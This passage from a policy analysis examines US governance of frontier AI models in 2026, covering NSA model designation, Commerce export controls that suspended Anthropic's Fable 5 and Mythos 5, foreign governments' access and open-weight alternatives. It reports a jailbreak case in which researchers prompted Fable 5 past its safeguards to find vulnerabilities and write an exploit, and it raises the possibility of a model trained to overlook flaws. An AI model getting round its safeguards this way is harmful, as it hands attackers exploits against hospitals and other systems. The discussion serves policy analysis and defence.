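Conner thinks the export controls contradict the order's promise. Legally, this seems too strong, since the promise covers only section 3 and Commerce used a different power. But the promise therefore protects companies very little, because an official who wants to stop a release can use another law instead of the framework.

On the practical question, Conner has the better argument, at least for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had a product ready and waited for the government to agree before selling it widely, as a company does when it needs a licence. But OpenAI had none of the protections that a licensing law would normally include, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal. It is less certain that this has become the normal procedure, because the only evidence is one delay and one forced suspension, both of which happened before officials had finished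 the framework.

Conner also worries about favouritism. In Conner's hypothetical example, a president uses a secret list to make his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. Publishing the criteria and the list would make this much harder.

He accepts the government having the power to stop a dangerous model, but wants Congress to grant it temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. An article in War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion for commercial reasons. It argues that unpredictable pauses in access to American models push customers towards cheaper Chinese ones, and that the country needs the kind of formal body the order was written to avoid. If so, a clear licensing rule might harm American companies less than an unpredictable voluntary system.

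### From the Commerce Department to the NSA

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, did most government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed during the Biden administration to let NIST examine major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to pre-release tests, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Officials were not blocking releases, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* suggested that the reviews could affect how and when models came out.

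These agreements had weaknesses too. The earlier ones did not require public reporting or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI also had fewer staff and less computing power than the companies it tested, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told ABC 17 News. In the same month, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were competing over who should run the tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

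The order largely settled that dispute in the NSA's favour. NIST must be consulted on section 3 as a whole, but it is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult when designating a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian regulator. The reported framework softens this a little, because officials from several agencies carry out the review.

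The public may have lost information as a result. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asks about reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If the reports are right, the public can see neither those findings nor the NSA's benchmark results, and outsiders have to rely more on the companies and on Britain's institute.

CISA, the agency that a water company or hospital would normally turn to for help, has had trouble getting access. In April the NSA was using Mythos Preview and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA had access even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

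### An agency that defends and attacks

The NSA is well placed to test AI models because its staff break into foreign systems for a living. They can tell a model that solves puzzles from one that could defeat a well-defended target, and they can compare the model's methods with secret ones. Representative Jim Himes said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). By August, the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

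But the same agency benefits from vulnerabilities that stay unpatched. Suppose its staff receive a new model 30 days before any trusted partner and use it to search the hospital's X-ray program for flaws. They find the missing length check on the second day. They could tell the manufacturer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign hospital that treats a general. If they keep it secret, American hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Early access gives the agency a month in which few others can use the same model to find the flaw.

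The order makes the government's access subject to "use" requirements, which could limit officials to testing. Any such limit would be in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exists. The administration has also encouraged use beyond testing. On 5 June Trump signed a separate memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

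By early June, Anthropic engineers were reportedly already helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Small Wars Journal cautions that the extent of this work is unconfirmed. It is hardly surprising that an intelligence agency would use a hacking tool, but it becomes a problem when the agency also helps choose who else gets it, because a partner that patches widely used software may fix a flaw the agency relies on. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a partner for this reason, but such evidence would be very hard to find under the present rules.

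The NSA's control over these models is incomplete, even though the order put its director in charge of designating them. Three weeks after the order, in late June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 because the White House had imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The limits were meant to keep a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, but they also took it away from some of the government's own specialists. This could happen because the agency depended on access that others could cut off, and because another part of the government had acted against the supplier.

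The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each partner does.

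Publishing the criteria would be easy and would help immediately. The research centres are a weaker safeguard. They could catch a technical error, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, so they would be in a poor position to object if the agency's interest in spying influenced a decision.

### Who could block a release under the new bills?

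By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to write the government's power to stop a model into law. None has been enacted. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Each would put a civilian department in charge of decisions that now depend on the NSA and the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told reporters in August that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

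The bills differ in what a company would have to do before a release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company could have trouble predicting what would lead the government to block its model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing any advanced model. This is licensing, so the company would have to wait even if officials had found nothing wrong.

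The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies so they could see a model long before it was ready to sell. The government could also require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, so it could impose conditions during development as well as at release. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have matched Mythos Preview by then.

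## Can export controls govern access to a model?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They suit items that a seller ships to a buyer, such as machine tools or advanced chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two AI models that people use over the internet without receiving a copy. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later, and a lawsuit against them ended without a ruling, so American law still doesn't settle whether a model's answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

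### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or any "foreign person", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered a hospital in Lyon, a German student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

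The two sides give different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The events began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Trump adviser David Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the episode a misunderstanding over a narrow jailbreak,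 for which the government had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight that were asked to write the exploit succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Its importance also depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and restricting it because it has a sensitive ability at all. The second, broader approach is easier to administer, and there is a serious argument for it, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread.

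Anthropic has the better case on the Amazon jailbreak. If Haiku could write the exploit, blocking Fable did not keep it from attackers. But Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and on the first afternoon officials could not be sure how much more of its hacking ability the jailbreak might release. That uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days while engineers investigated. It is a weaker reason for keeping the models from everyone for two weeks, particularly if the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, as a person close to the company told Reuters.

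The order also took a tool away from defenders, as Project Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5 three days after receiving it. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that more than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the ban. They warned that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

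Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

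By then Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted more harmless coding. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their research. Some of these measures are sensible, but the government obtained them by negotiating with one company whose main products were off the market, and they apply to models Anthropic had not yet built. No published rule placed the same duties on its competitors.

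### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Commerce normally publishes a list of controlled items, but these letters let its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia had received them as recently as 2025. The letters are quick partly because fewer people have to agree. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that BIS can issue them without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reports.

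The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using the power against every foreign person worldwide. A narrower order would let a Chinese intelligence officer open an account in Canada, which Commerce could cite to defend the broad scope. But the officer could also open an account in the name of an American company, which the order would not have restricted.

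The other power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

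Both powers depend on there being an export to license. Suppose the company behind the hospital's X-ray program employs an engineer in Toronto. She pastes the code into Fable 5 and asks what is wrong with it, and the model replies that the program doesn't check the length of the incoming image. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export, first of all, as sending an item out of the United States. Here only a few paragraphs of text have crossed the border, not the model's weights, and Lutnick's letter controlled the models without mentioning particular answers.

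If the engineer were instead in Boston on a temporary visa, nothing would cross a border, and Commerce would have to call the exchange a "deemed export". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip company that shows a secret manufacturing process to a Chinese engineer in Texas has legally exported the process to China.

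Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. The engineer in Boston has seen only what Fable wrote about her own program, not the model's weights, design or source code, so nothing has been released to her under this rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

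Past practice also counts against Commerce. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on for the view that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. Although legislatures sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt, the House vote makes it harder for Commerce to claim that it already has this power.

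### Commerce's best reply

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that letting a rival question a model is close to handing it over, because the rival could use the answers to rebuild much of it. Training a model on a stronger model's answers in this way is called distillation. The article responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. A patient expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The analogy is limited because that exclusion applies only inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software, although Anthropic does not give its users the model in any form.

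A stronger reply is Rozenshtein's argument that export rules could cover some of what a model writes, because they define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable sent someone abroad a step-by-step method for building controlled attack software, information would clearly have left the country, and Commerce would not need a theory about the model's weights.

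This would justify requiring a licence for certain dangerous answers, but Lutnick also blocked harmless ones, such as recipes and payroll spreadsheets. He also did not name any controlled item that the models would help someone build. To defend the whole ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block the dangerous answers. Its own staff may have weakened that case, because Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

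No judge has weighed these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

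Kessler seemed content to leave the threat in place. According to S&P Global, he told Congress that AI companies were now aware of the bureau's power to restrict their models if they bypassed the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. A company might well win a court challenge to another such letter, but it would have to obey the letter until the court ruled. It could lose more from two weeks without its best product than from agreeing to whatever officials asked.

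### An earlier attempt to define a hacking tool

Governments had already tried, over eight years, to write export rules for hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and enforce them through their own laws. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

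The negotiators defined intrusion software by how it works. It is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and it then takes or changes data, or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. Because defenders exchange samples of malicious software every day, the negotiators left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead placed controls on the products that create, deliver or operate it, and on the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

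Security researchers objected that this still covered much of their ordinary work. For example, a researcher in Ohio might build a booby-trapped X-ray image to prove that a hospital program has a flaw. She could send the image to the manufacturer in Germany without a licence. But if she also explained how she got past the server's defences, she might be exporting knowledge for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' networks had a similar problem, because their products also generate and deliver exploits.

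When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences to keep discussing vulnerabilities across borders. The same year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications, although such contests exist partly to help manufacturers find and fix flaws.

Commerce dropped its draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and they narrowed the control on software. Commerce published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It lets companies send most of these items to most customers without a licence. It is much stricter for government customers in countries of concern, and it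 requires a licence when an exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

The first definition failed because attackers' and testers' tools work in the same way, so a technical description that covers one also covers the other. The later rules were better because they also depend on who will receive a tool and what they want it for. This is easier to judge when there are few customers. In 2016, for example, Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team, which then needed separate approval for its sales outside the European Union. Officials could then assess each government that wanted to buy its spyware.

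A general model is even harder to define as a controlled item than spyware, because spyware has a main purpose, whereas Fable's hacking skill comes with its coding skill. If officials defined a controlled model by its score on a hacking test, every good coding model would eventually reach the threshold. If they defined it by purpose, they would have to know what each user intended. When the engineer in Toronto asks about the flaw so that her company can fix it, the answer looks like the vulnerability disclosure that the 2017 exemption protects, but a thief who pasted in the same code would get the same answer.

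Formal export rules also take too long to write. Eight years passed between the Wassenaar listing and the American rule, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. A private letter is much faster, which helps explain why the Commerce Department used one, but it skips the public comments that exposed the mistakes in the 2015 draft.

### Weights, named users and everyone else

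Export controls fit model weights best because weights are a file that a company either sends or does not send. According to Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein, existing law could probably treat access to weights as access to technology. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, so Commerce would need a new one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a holding category for new technologies and publish the technical features that concern it, which would at least let every developer know what is controlled.

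Even a rule limited to weights would apply to foreign engineers inside American AI companies, and Rozenshtein points out that these might be the people needed to repair a faulty safeguard. Commerce could license them by name or exempt them as a group, as Lutnick did on 26 June. The rule would also be useless for weights a developer had already published.

Export controls can also govern access by named users. Lutnick's list of approved organisations for Mythos 5 worked much like an ordinary export licence, because Anthropic already knew its Mythos customers and could match their accounts to the list. The organisations' foreign employees still needed an explicit exemption. Without it, a bank in New York would have had to bar any foreign members of its security team from using the model.

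In November Commerce restricted one kind of remote use without claiming that the use was an export. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in other countries. An interim rule now requires a licence for such chips when they go into data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control applies to the physical chips, and the data centre's operator has to find out where its large customers are headquartered. A determined customer could hide behind a shell company, but checking the ownership of large customers is much less work than checking the citizenship of everyone who queries a model.

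Export control is a poor tool for a general service. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Checking all their passports would have been very expensive, with some loss of privacy, and would have shown their nationality but not their intentions. The controls would then have blocked a French nurse who wanted help with her rota but not an American criminal. Filters and account monitoring are imperfect, but they are at least based on what a person is trying to do.

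Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a system built for controlling things can govern capabilities. The June letter's one practical merit was speed. If someone published a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable's hacking ability and Anthropic refused to act, the government would need a way to stop the model that same evening, and Congress has not provided one. But an emergency power does not need to depend on nationality. The temporary, court-supervised power that Conner wants Congress to grant could suspend a dangerous model for everyone.

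## What can countries without access do?

Most foreign governments that have Anthropic's Mythos models had to bargain for them, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency waited five months. A country without access still benefits when others fix widely used software, but it has to secure the software that only it uses. It can do much of that work with weaker models that are already on sale or free to download. Building a comparable model would take years.

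### Who got Mythos, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, and politicians elsewhere soon asked why their own countries could not. The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* quotes South Korean lawmaker Lee Haemin complaining that Britain had access while South Korea, which wants to be one of the top three AI powers, did not. Anthropic had also left out India, and cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that the Indian finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said officials were talking to Washington, Anthropic and organisations already testing the model.

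The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 22 May Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her of plans to give Japan's government and companies access to Mythos within two weeks. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eleven days after her statement, so American officials were involved in Anthropic's decisions about access abroad before the order, at least by relaying them.

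On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Reuters reports that South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, joined alongside major Korean companies. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reports that India gained access for critical sectors, and Santos Andrade's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos AI access to Australia and 14 other countries* reports that Australia also gained access.

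Much less is known about Africa and Latin America. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so it is unclear from its announcement whether any were in either region. Anthropic put the number of countries at more than 15, a small fraction of the UN's 193 members, and said it intended to expand its geographical reach "much further".

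The new members' access soon proved fragile. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* describes how the June export controls interrupted South Korea's access ten days after it joined. When the US government lifted the controls on 30 June, some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government.

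### Five months of negotiation in Brussels

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. After Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, the company offered ENISA access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU had to set up suitable safeguards before ENISA could get access.

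*Anthropic opens Mythos*, from heise online, reports that the two sides also had to settle how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. This is reasonable to negotiate, because if ENISA uses Mythos to search a hospital network, details of the network and its flaws pass through an American company's service, and US intelligence agencies collect such flaws.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). OpenAI had given the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). Comparing the two companies on this basis is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was also selling Astra to the public. But ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model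 that OpenAI had announced only in August (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute did not have it either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A government that gains access to one version may therefore have to seek access again for the next.

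### What a country loses, and what it gets anyway

The clearest loss is that nobody examines software that only one country depends on. In May, before India had Mythos, its cybersecurity agency was testing Aadhaar, the national identity programme, and government login systems, while Infosys was looking for flaws in Finacle, its widely used banking software. Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS Join India's Mythos AI Risk Assessment* reports that organisations were using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos. American companies had little reason to search Aadhaar for flaws, and India was unlikely to invite them to.

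Opus was probably a better substitute for Mythos than it sounds. Epoch AI saw Mythos's clearest lead in exploiting flaws rather than finding them, so India could have found many of the same flaws with Opus, though it may have had more trouble telling which ones an attacker could use.

Countries without access may also learn about flaws later. If the maker of the X-ray program fixes its missing length check, hospitals in Nairobi and Boston can download the new version on the same day, but the Boston hospital may have had a private warning weeks earlier. Glasswing partners may share findings with regulators, government agencies and other companies, according to Virtual Uncle, a blog relaying what Anthropic told Reuters. The partners choose whom to tell, so a country with no connection to any of them would probably hear last.

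Even with access to Mythos, a hospital still has to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. In October, four months after South Korea joined Glasswing, The Korea Herald's *The repair gap* (2026) complained that the government could announce a threat in seconds but might need days to find out whether anyone had fixed it.

A government without access to a model also has trouble judging what others tell it. A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for emergency repairs cannot check Anthropic's claims about unpatched flaws, so it has to trust the company or the US government. Britain's published tests help, but they don't show how another government's networks would hold up. ENISA can now run its own tests, but neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. The Next Web notes that different versions can give different results.

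Despite these losses, every country benefits from repairs to shared software. Anthropic reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. When Apple or the Linux maintainers fix one, the patch is available to users everywhere. Patches help least where people use old versions that the manufacturer no longer updates. Some countries can also buy products that run Mythos in the background. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber response team, told its readers about these products in August in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

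### Allied complaints and the American case for caution

The June suspension angered governments that had considered themselves friends of the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other G7 leaders that the suspension showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. A British member of parliament, Al Carns, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also quotes the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, who said that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never quite felt" what that meant.

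The dispute continued when Trump attended the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies wanted access to the models and Washington was deciding who would get it, but that the official programme was expected to barely mention the subject. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they acted first, but most of them could not act without American approval. NATO belongs to Glasswing, but its membership does not give power companies in member countries access to the model.

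American officials had reasons to be careful. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, Stanciuc reports, so a foreign partner who lost control of an account could put American secrets at risk. Every new organisation with access also gives thieves more accounts to try to steal. The most specific worry concerned SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that reportedly joined Glasswing in June. Unnamed sources in *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* said the export controls followed a quarrel over the company's access, which arose because officials alleged it had ties to China.

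If the allegation was right, it justified removing SK Telecom, but not cutting off Japanese banks or British hospitals. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that defenders gain most when as many of them as possible have the tools, even if some attackers get them too, and that allies will not build on technology Washington may withdraw without warning. The first claim is less convincing for a model that writes exploits freely than for one that only finds and repairs flaws. But the risk of a leak depends mainly on how well an organisation protects its accounts and whom it answers to, and Washington could check both for each applicant.

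### Bargaining, alone or together

Bilateral bargaining has been the fastest route. Japan had access eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bargaining costs little, but it helps to have something the other side wants. Samsung and SK hynix had invested in Anthropic before they joined Glasswing, and Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that their stakes were worth on the order of a trillion won (several hundred million dollars). There is no evidence that the investment secured their places, and few countries have companies that could invest on that scale.

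A government that wins access this way still depends on a company and on Washington, either of which can later change its mind. The government may also have its own doubts about using the model. India had lobbied hard for access, but Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ Over Security Fears* reported a ban there.

Countries can also ask for access as a group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers, which have influence but not the resources of the United States or China, are stronger together. The EU is the best example so far, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, serves 27 countries and got its model three months after Japan did. Members of a group have to agree on terms among themselves before they can negotiate with anyone else, and a member that already has good access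 gains little by waiting for the rest.

Pooling looks more useful after countries gain access, because testing a model takes secure computers and scarce specialists. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a common plan for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, Techzine reports. Several small countries could share such a platform if none could staff its own. The EU's wider AI cybersecurity plan, published in July, consisted mostly of recommendations, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). Others have proposed a shared service open to many more countries.

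### Building a model or downloading one

Europe's plans show how expensive independence would be. In June the European Commission announced a package meant to attract roughly €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. It hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but it has not confirmed where the money will come from, Nolan reports. France's Mistral, the EU's strongest AI company, was in talks to raise $3.5 billion but still trailed its American rivals.

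This is much too slow to help with Mythos, which other companies will probably have matched long before the data centres are built. The better argument for building is that nobody in Washington could switch off the resulting systems. Wachter suggests smaller, more efficient models, which would be cheaper and might be good enough. Countries could also make themselves hard to do without. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recommends specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, as South Korea has done with memory chips.

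Countries without access can download a Chinese open-weight model today for free. A country that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send its code abroad, and no foreign government can cut off the service. The best evidence for this option comes from the tests of Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.7, not from any government's experience. Both models trail the best American ones, but either could be useful for a first search of a tax website's code for vulnerabilities.

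The country would still need suitable computers and people who can check the results. It would also have to consider whether a Chinese developer had trained the model to overlook certain flaws. Running the model on an isolated machine would stop it from sending secrets abroad but would not reveal the flaws it had missed, so it would be sensible to compare its findings with those of a second model. Using a Chinese model could also harm relations with Washington, which wants its partners to choose American AI.

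### Access as a condition of entry

A large market can demand access by law. Before ENISA had Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would secure access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Those powers, under the EU's AI Act, took effect on 2 August, and ENISA was testing the model less than six weeks later. The Commission has not said whether the threat led to ENISA getting access. By the time testing began, Washington had also lifted its controls, and the talks had been going on since May.

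The EU's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect two years after the act came into force, and the AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people. The right to inspect a model for dangers also doesn't include permission to use it to search for vulnerabilities in European hospitals' systems. Anthropic was not trying to sell Mythos widely, so a threat to keep it out of Europe would have put little pressure on the company. The EU's leverage came mainly from products such as Fable, which Anthropic does want to sell there.

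India has pressed for a different condition, that Anthropic host its Claude models inside the country. Officials argue that banks, telecoms and other critical services cannot rely on systems run abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would keep Indian data in India. But it would probably require Anthropic to put a copy of the weights there, which would give thieves another target and Washington a much clearer case for export controls than it had in June.

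Small and poor countries can't use this kind of pressure, because banning Fable would hurt their own programmers more than it would hurt Anthropic. But they can afford to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, and an older or open-weight model could do part of the same work on a land registry or a payments system. Engineers who can confirm and repair the flaws are harder to find, so neighbouring countries might do better to share a team of them than to lobby separately for access to Mythos.

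## How long can a lead be kept?

The best models that anyone can download are about four to seven months behind the best American ones in hacking ability. Restricting a model gives defenders roughly that long to repair their software before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. A competitor can end the lead sooner by training on the stronger model's answers, stealing its weights or getting into the restricted service. A hospital that needs four months to install fixes can finish in time only if it starts early.

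### How far behind are other models?

In June the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind America's. Newer figures mostly fall within that range, though they measure different things. Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into one index, then works out when the leading models first reached a given score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking tests.

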